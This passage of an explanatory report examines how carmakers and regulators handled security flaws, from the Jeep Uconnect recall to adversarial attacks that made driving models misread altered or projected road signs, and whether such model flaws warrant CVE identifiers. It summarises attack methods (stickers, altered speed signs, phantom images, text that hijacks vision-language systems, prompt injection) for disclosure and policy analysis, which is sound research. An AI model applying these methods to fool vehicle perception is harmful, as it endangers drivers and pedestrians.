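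There is no obvious equivalent for a driving model that misreads altered signs. The sign reaches the model through the camera, so no company in between could filter it out. The closest option would be to disable the feature remotely, either everywhere or in certain places, until a better model is ready. A robotaxi operator could do that overnight, but a carmaker would be taking away something its customers had paid for.

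### How many vehicles got the update

After a recall, the manufacturer must send NHTSA regular counts of completed repairs. The figures below come from FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Quarter | Vehicles repaired | Vehicles recalled | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2015 | 537,305 | 1,416,376 | 37.9% |
| October to December 2015 | 967,732 | 1,416,376 | 68.3% |
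| January to March 2016 | 1,058,533 | 1,416,709 | 74.7% |
| April to June 2016 | 1,134,759 | 1,416,709 | 80.1% |

The count of repaired vehicles includes any that a dealer inspected and found not to need the update. Progress slowed sharply after 2015. The share of vehicles repaired rose by 30 percentage points in the last quarter of 2015, but by only about six in the first quarter of 2016 and five in the second.

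By mid-2016, 281,950 vehicles remained unrepaired. Of these, FCA US couldn't deliver notices for 8,943, and another 3,516 had been scrapped, exported or stolen. Most of the remaining owners had presumably received a letter and a USB drive but hadn't installed the update. This mattered less than it might have because Sprint had stopped distant attackers from reaching the cars. Leaving one in five vehicles unrepaired would have been a serious failure if the update had been the only protection.

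### NHTSA's check of the repair

On 24 July 2015, the day after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ15-004), an inquiry into whether a recall is adequate. Investigators looked at whether FCA US had identified every affected model, whether the repair worked and whether the radios had other security flaws.

In September, NHTSA (2015) sent the company a long list of questions. It asked for the reports of every security test on these vehicles, including those from before the recall, and for the company's analysis of possible attacks from when it designed the cars and the repair. It also asked how a radio confirmed that new software came from a legitimate source. The company had until 6 November to answer and risked a fine of up to $7,000 a day if it didn't.

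*Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, on CarComplaints.com, reproduces NHTSA's closing summary. Investigators found 30 complaints or field reports in which an owner suspected hacking, 29 from the company's files and one from NHTSA's own. Twenty-six of them arrived after the Wired article. Most were about features such as the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported engine stalls and one reported sudden acceleration. None of the reports involved the steering and braking effects that the researchers had demonstrated, and NHTSA did not confirm any hacking.

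The timing suggests that many owners had read about the Jeep and then blamed hackers for ordinary faults. The absence of confirmed attacks is reassuring only to the extent that the cars could have recorded one. NHTSA evidently saw this problem, because it asked FCA US how its vehicles detected attacks and stored evidence of them. Investigators would have the same difficulty with a crash caused by stickers on a road sign, which could look just like an ordinary mistake by the model if the car saved no camera images.

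NHTSA also reported that an outside security company had tested the repairs, and concluded that the measures taken by Sprint and FCA US "appear to have eliminated" the vulnerabilities. The uncertainty in that wording became important in a lawsuit that four owners had filed against FCA US and Harman in 2015. They argued that they had paid too much for insecure cars and that the recall hadn't cured the problem. They blamed the radio's design and its installation, which new software might not fix.

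The court's orders are in FCA US's *Appendix* (2018). FCA US argued that NHTSA had already ruled the problem fixed, but in 2016 the judge, Michael Reagan, found that the agency had made no conclusive ruling. He also held that the owners could not use state law to obtain a court-ordered recall, because this would interfere with NHTSA's powers. In 2018 he found a genuine dispute over whether the repair had worked.

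The dispute never went to trial. In July 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the owners had produced no evidence that they had overpaid. According to Justia's summary of *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), regulators determined that the update eliminated the vulnerability, but NHTSA's own wording was less definite. If a conventional repair that engineers could test directly left room for doubt, a retrained model would leave much more.

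### The supplier's other customers

Harman also sold radios to other carmakers, so NHTSA opened a separate inquiry, EQ15-005, into whether their vehicles had the same flaw. Harman's chief executive, Dinesh Paliwal, had said in August 2015 that they didn't, because each carmaker adapts the equipment to its own needs.

NHTSA came to the same view. Hackett (2016), in *Jeep Hacking Defect Found Not to Affect Volkswagen and Audi*, reported that the agency closed the inquiry on 4 January 2016 after clearing Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley. One of the differences, according to *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking* on CarComplaints.com, was that Audi kept its wireless services on separate hardware and put a gateway between groups of vehicle systems, which made it harder for an intruder to get from one group to another.

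The result shows that a supplier's name is a poor guide to which cars are dangerous. The same would probably be true of a perception model that several carmakers bought. Misreading a stop sign is less dangerous in a car that also checks a map, so an investigator would have to test each carmaker's complete system as well as the model.

### How other hacking reports ended

General Motors had a similar problem several years before Fiat Chrysler. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Washington found that they could take over a 2009 Chevrolet Impala remotely through OnStar, GM's built-in communications system. According to Zeus News, they told GM and NHTSA privately in the spring of 2010. They published their research in 2011 without naming the car and gave their attack code only to GM.

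Softpedia reports that GM and the network operator Verizon tried that year to stop the OnStar computers from communicating with anything except GM's own servers. As mentioned above, this block failed, but a wireless update that GM sent out from November 2014 to early 2015 worked. Emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (2015), whose title refers to an information-sharing bill and not the agency, quotes a Wired passage that describes GM as silently sending the update to millions of vehicles. The researchers were surprised to learn that GM could update the cars this way.

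In an article about the case, the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015) highlighted the five years GM had needed. One of the researchers, Karl Koscher, told reporters that the team had kept quiet because it thought the industry wasn't ready to produce a quick fix. After watching GM's progress, he came to believe that researchers should go public.

By 2015 GM responded much faster, at least to a simpler flaw. Fortune (2015) reported that the security researcher Samy Kamkar had found a weakness in the company's OnStar phone app, which let an attacker unlock and start a car. GM learned of it on 29 July and had changed its server by the next morning. Later that day it found that iPhone users were still at risk and fixed the iPhone app.

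In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, told Tesla that its researchers could remotely apply the brakes of a moving Model S. Tesla sent its cars a wireless update within ten days, and Keen Lab then made the finding public.

In November 2024 Sam Curry, who had reported the Tesla data leak in 2019, and Shubham Shah found a flaw in a web portal for Subaru employees. It would have let an intruder locate, unlock and start customers' cars. Curry wrote in January 2025 that Subaru had fixed the flaw within a day.

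| Flaw | Maker learned of it | Time to fix | Who had to act | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, OnStar computer | Spring 2010 | Nearly 5 years | GM, by wireless update | No |
| Fiat Chrysler, Uconnect radio | January 2014 | 18 months for the update; network block 2 days after the Wired article | Sprint for the block; owners or dealers for the update | Yes |
| GM, OnStar phone app | July 2015 | 1 day | GM; iPhone users had to update the app | No |
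| Tesla, Model S | September 2016 | 10 days | Tesla, by wireless update; owners had to accept it | No |
| Subaru, employee web portal | November 2024 | 1 day | Subaru | No |

The quickest repairs were on servers, where the company could make the change itself. A driving model runs inside the car, so at best its maker could do what Tesla did, which was to send an update and persuade owners to install it. Ten days would be very optimistic for a model that must be retrained and fully retested. A wireless connection doesn't guarantee a quick fix, since GM had one and still took five years.

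Publicity seems to have mattered at least as much as technology. NHTSA heard about the GM flaw in 2010, and no recall followed. It received the Jeep report on 20 July 2015 and asked for a recall the next day, when Wired published the story. Fiat Chrysler objected that publishing explicit instructions would help criminals, which is a serious concern. But Miller and Valasek released their technical details only in August, after the block and the update were available and they had checked that the update worked. For about two weeks, the public knew what an attacker could do to a Jeep but not how to do it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a driving model could follow the same order, describing the failure first and withholding the altered sign.

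It is harder to explain why the Jeep flaw led to a recall and the Tesla flaw didn't, since both let a stranger interfere with the brakes. Tesla had sent out its repair before the public heard of the problem, whereas Fiat Chrysler needed more than a million owners to act. That gave Fiat Chrysler a practical reason to send letters, but the legal duty to recall a defective vehicle is the same however the repair is delivered. Anyone can look up how many Jeeps and other Fiat Chrysler vehicles still lacked the update in mid-2016, but Tesla never had to file such a count because there was no recall.

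## What happened when researchers reported flaws in driving models

Since 2019, several research teams have deliberately caused errors in the trained models of cars on sale and published their results. No published account of these cases mentions a repair to those models. The makers usually replied that there was nothing to repair, and some of their reasons are much better than others.

### Keen Lab and Tesla Autopilot, 2019

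Tencent Keen Security Lab, which had reported the Model S braking flaw in 2016, later studied Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the researchers broke into the Autopilot computer of a Model S and steered the car with a gamepad, even though the driver hadn't switched Autopilot on. Without connecting to the car, they also made the automatic wipers start when they shouldn't have and made Autopilot steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. CERT/CC says in its general notice on adversarial inputs that the lane test took place on a closed road course.

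According to The Register (2019), Keen Lab found the flaws in 2017 and 2018 and reported them to Tesla. The lab published them in March 2019. Tesla treated the break-in as a security problem and said that its updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability before the lab reported it. Keen Lab gives a slightly different account, in which Tesla fixed the flaws that let the lab into the Autopilot computer immediately after hearing about them.

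Tesla announced no change to the models. It said that drivers would never encounter the conditions of the wiper test, that the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could control the wipers manually. It called the lane result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly praised the researchers' "solid work", and a spokesperson told FreightWaves (*Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*) that the project had taken extraordinary time and skill. But the report did not qualify for a reward under Tesla's bug bounty, which at the time paid up to $15,000. The break-in may not have qualified because Tesla had already fixed the flaw that allowed it. The other two findings probably didn't qualify because, as the spokesperson stressed, they relied on changes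 to the car's surroundings. Keen Lab stood by its conclusions and asked makers to pay attention to the "potential product defects" it had exposed.

### McAfee and Mobileye cameras, 2020

The security company McAfee spent 18 months on a similar project, which it published in February 2020. Its researchers tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, which both read speed limits with a Mobileye camera. The camera read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed. The testers braked well before the car reached it. The acceleration seemed to occur only with the first version of the cruise control feature, and only if the driver switched it on in a particular way.

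McAfee reported the flaw to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October, more than four months before publishing its findings. Both companies thanked the researchers and showed interest, but neither mentioned any plan to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said more recent versions of its system handled these cases. McAfee tried a 2020 car with the latest version, and it did not appear to make the same mistake, although the researchers described this testing as very limited.

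If Mobileye was right, people who bought newer cars were better protected, and a supplier can correct this kind of error when it designs a new product. But this didn't help owners of older cars. Fiat Chrysler also fixed its new vehicles first, but it eventually offered the Jeep update to existing owners too. Outsiders also can't easily judge Mobileye's statement, because the newer version might resist only alterations similar to McAfee's.

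Keen Lab's and McAfee's results are too old to be evidence of how a current Tesla would behave. Keen Lab tested a 2018 version of Tesla's software. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and the newest Teslas that McAfee looked at in 2020 didn't appear to read speed limit signs at all.

### What Mobileye counts as an attack

Mobileye had a similar disagreement with researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The researchers tested the Mobileye 630 Pro, a warning device that doesn't steer or brake, in a Renault Captur on a narrow university street. The device accepted a false sign and told the driver that the speed limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. Senior Mobileye executives discussed the result with a journalist for Ars Technica's *Signs from above* and insisted that it involved no exploit, vulnerability or flaw. In their view, the system had correctly read an image of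 a street sign.

The executives also objected to the word "spoofing" because a person could see that the sign was false. They used the word only for inputs that a person wouldn't be expected to recognise as an attack. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, objected to McAfee's result for nearly the opposite reason. According to Digital Trends, Intel disputed that the altered speed limit sign was an adversarial attack, because it might have fooled some human drivers too.

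Together, these two positions would exclude most of what an attacker might try. An alteration would count only if people didn't notice it and still read the sign correctly, while the model misread it. McAfee's sign may well have been such a case, since many people who saw it didn't realise that anyone had altered it.

The Ben-Gurion team also made a Tesla Model X stop for a pedestrian who wasn't there, and later misled Tesla's newest hardware with a false stop sign. Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a copy of a 2020 WIRED article, quotes Tesla's email to the team. Tesla told them, much as it had told Keen Lab, that Autopilot is only for fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

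### Tests on production cars since 2025

These early tests covered very few products, so they couldn't show how common the problem was. In March 2025, UC Irvine (2025) announced what its researchers called the first large-scale evaluation of traffic sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. They tested commercial systems against three representative types of attack from earlier research. Some cars failed to detect real signs, and others detected signs that didn't exist.

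The results the team presented at the NDSS security conference are more mixed than the university's announcement, which describes this as a matter of life and death. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they often failed on other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than laboratory studies had suggested.

The researchers think memory is one major reason why an attack that scores highly in the laboratory won't necessarily make a car miss a sign. Laboratory studies usually score a model image by image, but many commercial systems remember a sign after they have detected it, so a single detection may be enough. Suppose a model misses an altered stop sign in 90% of images. If a car takes 30 images on its approach and the errors are independent, it has about a 96% chance of detecting the sign at least once. Real errors aren't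 independent, because one image looks much like the next, so the true figure would be lower.

Memory makes false signs more effective, however, because the car can remember a sign after a single mistaken detection. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said this made it "much easier than we expected" to get a car to register a stop sign that wasn't there.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the sign recognition in cars from two leading brands. The researchers drove each car past a false sign ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory. The cars displayed a speed limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs.

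That is a higher success rate than many laboratory studies report, but it measures only what appeared on the car's screen. The researchers showed braking only in a simulator, not in either car. The simulated car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. A driver who sees a wrong speed limit on a screen can ignore it, so the danger depends on what else in the car uses that reading.

Neither study lets readers trace a flaw from the researchers' report to a repair. UC Irvine didn't identify the affected brands in its announcement or mention any response from their makers. The 2025 study's researchers hid the brands in their photographs because of responsible disclosure. Until someone names the brands, owners can't find out whether their cars are affected, and other researchers can't check whether a newer version does better.

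Other recent work concerns parts that carmakers might buy or models they might use in future. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two images. They made an obstacle appear to one camera up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. In a driving test, they also triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework, but they did not test a car on sale. They traced the weakness partly to how the cameras sample and calibrate images, so retraining a model might not remove it.

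Some newer systems use models that understand both images and language, which may create another weakness. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that written words in a machine's surroundings could take over its decisions. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* cautions that this isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. Makers have a chance to test for the problem before they sell such a system.

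### One camera in many brands

By McAfee's count, Mobileye's cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles in 2020. Not all of them had the version McAfee tested, but the figure shows how far a flaw in one supplier's model could spread. McAfee reported its findings to Mobileye and to one carmaker, Tesla. Any other carmaker with the same version would have had to learn about the flaw from Mobileye or the news.

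As with Harman's radios, the flaw might not have made all of those carmakers' cars dangerous. In the Teslas, the camera's reading could change the car's speed, while in the Renault it only produced a message for the driver. Neither Mobileye nor a carmaker could fully assess the risk alone, because Mobileye would know best how its model misread the sign and the carmaker would know best what its own car did with the result.

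It is also unclear who should have repaired the 2016 Teslas. Tesla sold the cars and could update their software, but Mobileye had developed the camera system. The two companies had stopped working together on new cars three years before McAfee's report. Tesla could perhaps have stopped the cruise control from using the camera's reading without changing the model. McAfee doesn't say whether either company considered this.

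In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) tested only open-source models and data. They sent their findings and a proposed defence to Mercedes, Tesla, Mobileye and two makers of camera sensors, Sony and OnSemi, because these companies' systems seemed similar to the one in the study. This is a sensible way to warn an industry, but each company can easily answer that nobody has shown the flaw in its own product. The researchers report no replies.

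In its 2022 guidelines, NHTSA recommends that carmakers give their suppliers clear security expectations, and that both keep a database of the hardware and software in each control unit, with a history of updates. When someone finds a vulnerability in a supplier's component, the carmaker can then quickly identify the affected vehicles. For a perception model, the database would be more useful if it also listed the car functions that rely on the model.

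### How well the makers' replies hold up

A supervising driver is a safeguard against some of these errors. If a car slowly accelerates towards 85 mph, the driver has several seconds to notice, and McAfee's testers had no trouble braking. The driver has much less time if the car steers towards oncoming traffic. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to notice and react. Sudden braking poses a different problem because the driver behind also has to react.

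Tesla's reply also depends on drivers following the manual. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the Ben-Gurion researchers, objected that people use Autopilot without paying full attention to the road, so the maker should reduce the threat regardless of its warnings. A driver who ignores clear instructions is partly responsible for what follows, but a maker that knows many people will ignore them can't count on drivers to catch every mistake.

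Nobody in a robotaxi supervises the driving. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to use such a method until there were truly autonomous vehicles, and that he hoped makers would have dealt with these flaws by then. By early 2025, Waymo was providing more than 150,000 autonomous rides a week, according to UC Irvine.

Robotaxi companies can instead argue that their vehicles don't depend on a camera alone. In *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers*, Mobileye told CBS News that autonomous vehicles would also use other technology and data, such as crowdsourced maps. Charlie Miller, one of the two researchers behind the Jeep disclosure, had become a security architect at the robotaxi company Cruise by 2020. He said the Ben-Gurion attack would not have worked on most truly autonomous cars because lidar measures distance and velocity and would not have detected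 the false images.

This is a good answer for a pedestrian who isn't there, but lidar is much less help with the number on a speed limit sign. A map would help with that, except where the limit has changed recently, for example at roadworks. Extra sensors also create a dilemma when they disagree. Ben Nassi, another member of the Ben-Gurion team, warned that a car that ignores everything its other sensors don't confirm will probably hit some real obstacles. Miller replied that vehicles with lidar had solved this problem. The Ben-Gurion team didn't test such vehicles, and the other tests on production cars described here also used consumer models, so they can't settle the argument. Waymo excludes vehicle research from its reward programme, which makes it harder for outsiders to provide the evidence.

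The complaint that a test was artificial is sometimes fair. Tesla was right that the wiper result had little to do with normal driving, and wipers that start on a dry day are more a nuisance than a hazard. McAfee called its own work "highly academic at this time". Brad Templeton (2020), in *Researchers fool an old Tesla into misreading a speed limit sign*, argued that such an attack was unlikely to happen outside a test or to cause danger if it did. UC Irvine's results partly support these doubts, since many attacks that succeed in a laboratory fail on a real car.

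Every safety test is artificial to some extent, including a crash test. A staged failure can reveal a weakness that dirt, damage or an unusual sign might also trigger without an attacker. The useful follow-up is to test the model on many ordinary signs in poor condition. If it reads them all correctly, the maker can reasonably treat the problem as sabotage. If it misreads some, the researchers have found an error that can also occur in ordinary driving.

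Some people would leave sabotage to the police. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that Keen Lab had not found a bug, and compared its altered road to a booby trap. He added that it would be extremely difficult to set a limit on how much such interference a car should withstand. That is true, and no maker can be expected to protect a car against everything a criminal might do to a road. Altering a real sign is already a crime in many places.

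However, breaking into a stranger's car by phone was also a crime in 2015, and Fiat Chrysler still had to deal with the flaw that allowed it. The law deters people less when they are unlikely to be caught, and the Ben-Gurion researchers said that their attack would leave little evidence. The law also helps only if somebody notices the sabotage. Of the 121 people surveyed for the 2025 study, only 21% took one of its false signs for a real one, while 90% recognised a genuine sign as real. Passers-by would have little reason to report an odd-looking object that they didn't recognise as a road sign.

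The same survey weakens the claim that human drivers would be fooled too. Mobileye made this claim about McAfee's sign, which some drivers could plausibly have misread. But Jalopnik's *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding* points out that nearly all drivers would suspect a mistake even if they saw a genuine 85 mph sign on a busy city street. The 2016 Tesla began to speed up. A maker could address this without improving the camera, by having the car reject speed limits that make no sense for the road.

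### No recall or formal investigation

The published accounts of these cases include no recall or formal investigation based on a deliberately misled driving model. NHTSA knew about the two early cases. Its voluntary guidelines cite McAfee's work as an example of road sign modification and Keen Lab's as an example of deliberately induced false positives in a machine learning system.

The researchers reported no crashes or injuries, and Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in Keen Lab's report. Fiat Chrysler could have said much the same about the Jeep in 2015, but NHTSA still asked for a recall. Fiat Chrysler had already agreed to fix that software vulnerability, however, while Tesla and Mobileye had offered no repair for the models in the cars the researchers tested.

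## Whether a model flaw counts as a security vulnerability

A model flaw can count as a security vulnerability, but the usual definitions are loose. When a Mobileye device accepted a false speed limit sign, the company's executives insisted that it had no vulnerability, though the same facts could also support the opposite conclusion under those definitions. Reports of model flaws also often lack much of what a security team needs to act on them.

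*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. In their view, whether a flaw is a vulnerability also depends on how people use the product. For example, trained models had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until companies put the models in self-driving cars.

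The 2020 rules for CVE identifiers were just as flexible. A flaw counted as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, whatever other companies thought. Mobileye could therefore have settled the argument by agreeing with the researchers. If the owner disagreed, an organisation that assigns the identifiers could still decide that the flaw violated the product's security policy.

### What a security team needs from a report

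During triage, a security team works out whether a report is real, how urgent it is and who should deal with it. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, written for AI companies that find bugs in software, lists what makes a record usable: reproducible evidence, the affected product and versions, a checked severity rating and, where feasible, a fix. The team also needs a way to confirm that the flaw is gone.

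| What the team needs | Phone app that doesn't check who owns the car | Driving model that misses an altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The app or its server | The car and its software version, though a supplier may have trained the model |
| Reproducible effect | Fails every time | Fails in a share of trials, under stated conditions |
| Severity score | Standard questions fit | Depends on what the car does after the misreading |
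| Fix | Add the check | Retraining, which may only partly work |
| Test that the flaw is gone | Repeat the request | Many trials, which cover only the alterations tried |

Naming the product and version causes the least trouble. *Securing AI*, a CSET paper on disclosure (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), warns that many models adapt to their users, so one person's copy may have a flaw that another's lacks. That applies more to a phone that learns its owner's face than to a fleet of cars that all use the same model to read road signs.

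A reproducible effect is harder to show, because everyone expects a trained model to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A company learns little from a report that its filter missed one email, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a small update of the training data. A report that describes an easy way past the filter is much more valuable. The same goes for a report of an alteration that makes a car miss most stop signs.

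Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the security policy. Suppose a carmaker accepts that its model will miss one stop sign in 100,000. Someone who can make a sign that the model misses half the time has clearly violated that policy. But the carmaker would first have to commit to a rate, and security analysts may find it hard to apply a policy based on probabilities.

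The fix is often the biggest obstacle. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle alterations to images. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The same types of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. No carmaker could responsibly accept that loss of accuracy on ordinary signs for partial protection against rare sabotage.

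Lohn and Hoffman also cite early evidence that a repair can create a new weakness. For example, defending a model against images altered to hide a tank may make it easier to alter images so that the model detects tanks that aren't there.

### CERT/CC's 2020 notice

In March 2020 CERT/CC published its notice on adversarial inputs, VU#425163, in the format it uses for ordinary vulnerabilities. It attributed the flaw to an algorithm, gradient descent, and not to any product. The formal definition comes down to one line. Suppose a trained network *f* gives the input *x* the label *y*. The network is vulnerable if someone can find an altered input *x′* for which

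|*x* − *x′*| < *ε*, but *f*(*x′*) = *y′* instead of *y*.

Here *ε* limits how much the altered input may differ from the original, and *y′* is a wrong label the attacker chooses. CERT/CC calls *ε* arbitrary, which makes more sense if it means that the tester chooses the limit. It can't mean "however small", because a tiny enough change won't alter how the network classifies an input that it places firmly in one category.

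The definition treats an image as a list of numbers and leaves out the camera, the distance, the weather and the car's reaction. It also describes stickers poorly, because a sticker can greatly change part of an image. Spring and colleagues explain that researchers often study small changes because the mathematics is manageable, but a real attacker may have no reason to keep the change small.

CERT/CC did not notify or list any vendors because its notice didn't concern a specific product. CERT/CC gave the flaw a severity score of 0 and left every component of the score blank. The zero must be a placeholder, since the notice lists the Autopilot lane test among its examples of the flaw's impact.

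Spring and colleagues, who included three of the notice's four authors, later tried to score the flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily someone can exploit a flaw and how much damage can follow. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, so they assumed a remote attacker who needed no login and could make a car crash. The result was 10.0, the maximum. They doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was unsuitable for such flaws.

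A score for one car would be more meaningful, but still debatable. If a scorer rated the attack as requiring physical access and difficult to carry out, and left the other answers unchanged, the CVSS formula would give 6.8, a medium score. The physical access rating is itself doubtful, because CVSS uses it for attackers who touch the vulnerable device, and this attacker touches only the sign. CVSS also has no metric for whether a driver is supervising the car.

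CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adding altered inputs to the training data (adversarial training) and designing the surrounding system to limit the harm if the model is misled. It warned that cleaning up inputs before they reach the model doesn't work against an attacker who knows about that defence.

This is sensible advice for a company that has never considered the problem. But a carmaker's engineers couldn't tell from the notice whether their own car would miss an altered sign, or how urgently they should act. They would have to design the tests themselves and decide what result was good enough.

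### CVE numbers for models

Spring and colleagues also concluded that the flaw in the notice seemed to deserve a CVE identifier under the 2020 rules. A single identifier would cover every affected product, since nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. But several analysts at CERT/CC preferred to call the flaw a weakness, a general type of error that belongs in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). That catalogue already had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that don't handle adversarial inputs adequately. Cisco reports that a later release updated the entry as an AI-related weakness.

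The researchers then considered numbers for individual trained models, which would be more useful for cars. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two person-detection models. A notice about those models could recommend a specific precaution, such as infrared cameras, while one about gradient descent could give only general advice.

The best argument for giving model flaws CVE identifiers is that security teams already organise their work around these identifiers. Scanning tools look them up by product version, and US civilian agencies generally have to patch only flaws that have one. If several carmakers bought the same traffic-sign reader, a public identifier for a flaw in it would help them all recognise that they had the same problem.

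The drawback is that practically every trained model would have an open entry with no complete fix, probably with a critical score. Many organisations require their staff to fix numbered flaws promptly, which would be impossible here. The number of entries is less of a concern, because Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred a year for models, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 48,171 CVEs for 2025.

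NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the best case against counting model flaws as security vulnerabilities. NVIDIA argues that a CVE identifier should refer to a distinct weakness that someone can fix. All trained models are susceptible to adversarial inputs, so users would learn nothing new from an entry for one model. NVIDIA would assign the identifier to the application that uses the model, except perhaps when someone sabotaged the model during training. NVIDIA sells technology for automated driving, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

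NVIDIA's argument is less convincing for cars. UC Irvine researchers found attacks that always worked on one commercial system but often failed on others, so some failures seem specific to a product. NVIDIA also expects the application to control access to the model or detect malicious inputs, but a car can't stop people from putting things in front of its camera.

However, the same reasoning supports a CVE identifier for the car itself. For example, the 2016 Tesla's missing check for implausible speed limits is a distinct, fixable fault.

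Some model flaws have received CVE identifiers and others have not. A flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving its models, received one in 2019. According to Cattell and colleagues, so did a flaw in a Proofpoint email security product that let outsiders build a copy of its model. A flaw that let researchers bypass Cylance's malware detector received only a notice from CERT/CC.

The CVE programme has spent at least two years considering whether model flaws count as vulnerabilities. A working group on AI started in August 2024. That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might decide what counts if the programme didn't, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's blog post for the security company Zafran, describes one of the group's early conclusions about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions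 in the text that a language model reads. Inputs that only get past a detector generally shouldn't receive a CVE identifier, but those that expose personal data can.

By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record its view that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The minutes mention prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files, but not altered physical objects. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI, but it focused on the growing number of bugs that AI tools find. Participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

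A researcher who reports that a car misreads a stop sign is most likely to get a CVE identifier if the maker accepts the flaw as a vulnerability, or if she can point to a missing safeguard elsewhere in the car's software.

### Other ways to handle model flaws

Lohn and Hoffman would keep coordinated disclosure but put mitigations first and have researchers inform users as well as vendors. Users could then act without waiting for a patch that may never come. Most drivers can do little with the information, but a carmaker that buys its sign reader from a supplier is also a user, and it can add a map check or restrict the feature if it knows about the flaw.

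Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Developers would publish the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limits. An independent panel would settle disputes, and an automated system would help verify reports.

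This would avoid much of the argument about what counts as an attack. If a carmaker had stated that its model should recognise stop signs with stickers on them, repeated failure to do so would be a flaw, whether a vandal or a concert promoter had put the stickers there. The panel would help with two problems that Cattell and colleagues foresee: reporters making an ordinary error rate look alarming, and companies rejecting valid reports with statistics that outsiders can't check.

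The developer writes the model card, so it could exclude anything awkward from the scope. The proposal partly deals with this problem by letting the scope expand to common uses that the developer didn't foresee. Automated verification would also be difficult for a car. A computer can replay saved images to a model, but that wouldn't show whether the car remembered a sign from an earlier image or braked for another reason.

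In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concentrate on getting reports to the right people. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and researchers often had to fill in several forms for the same flaw. FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that has six required fields. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, and the answers determine the later questions. The reporter can download the completed report or send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

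A similar service could have helped with McAfee's discovery, which affected a camera supplier with many customers. But the researchers designed FLARE-AI for general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, and consulted no carmakers or vehicle regulators. It doesn't format reports for regulators, and the researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster triage. It also can't make recipients fix flaws, and a report sent to the wrong recipient could spread the details of an unfixed flaw to more people than necessary.

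These proposals are compatible. A carmaker could publish a model card stating what its sign reader should handle, accept reports through a shared form, and use CVE identifiers only for faults in the surrounding software. The model card seems the most valuable part for cars, because without a stated standard the maker can call any failure expected behaviour.

### What 264 AI companies accept

AI companies' reporting rules differ in how they treat model flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies from nine categories of AI products listed by the research firm Gartner. They searched bug bounty platforms, a directory of security contacts, search engines and the companies' websites, and found 168 policies or contact pages. They also traced how the policies that mention AI had changed over time.

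The other 96 companies (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. A missing channel doesn't prove that a company ignores reports. The researchers may also have overlooked a few channels, though they point out that someone trying to report a flaw would probably have had the same trouble finding them.

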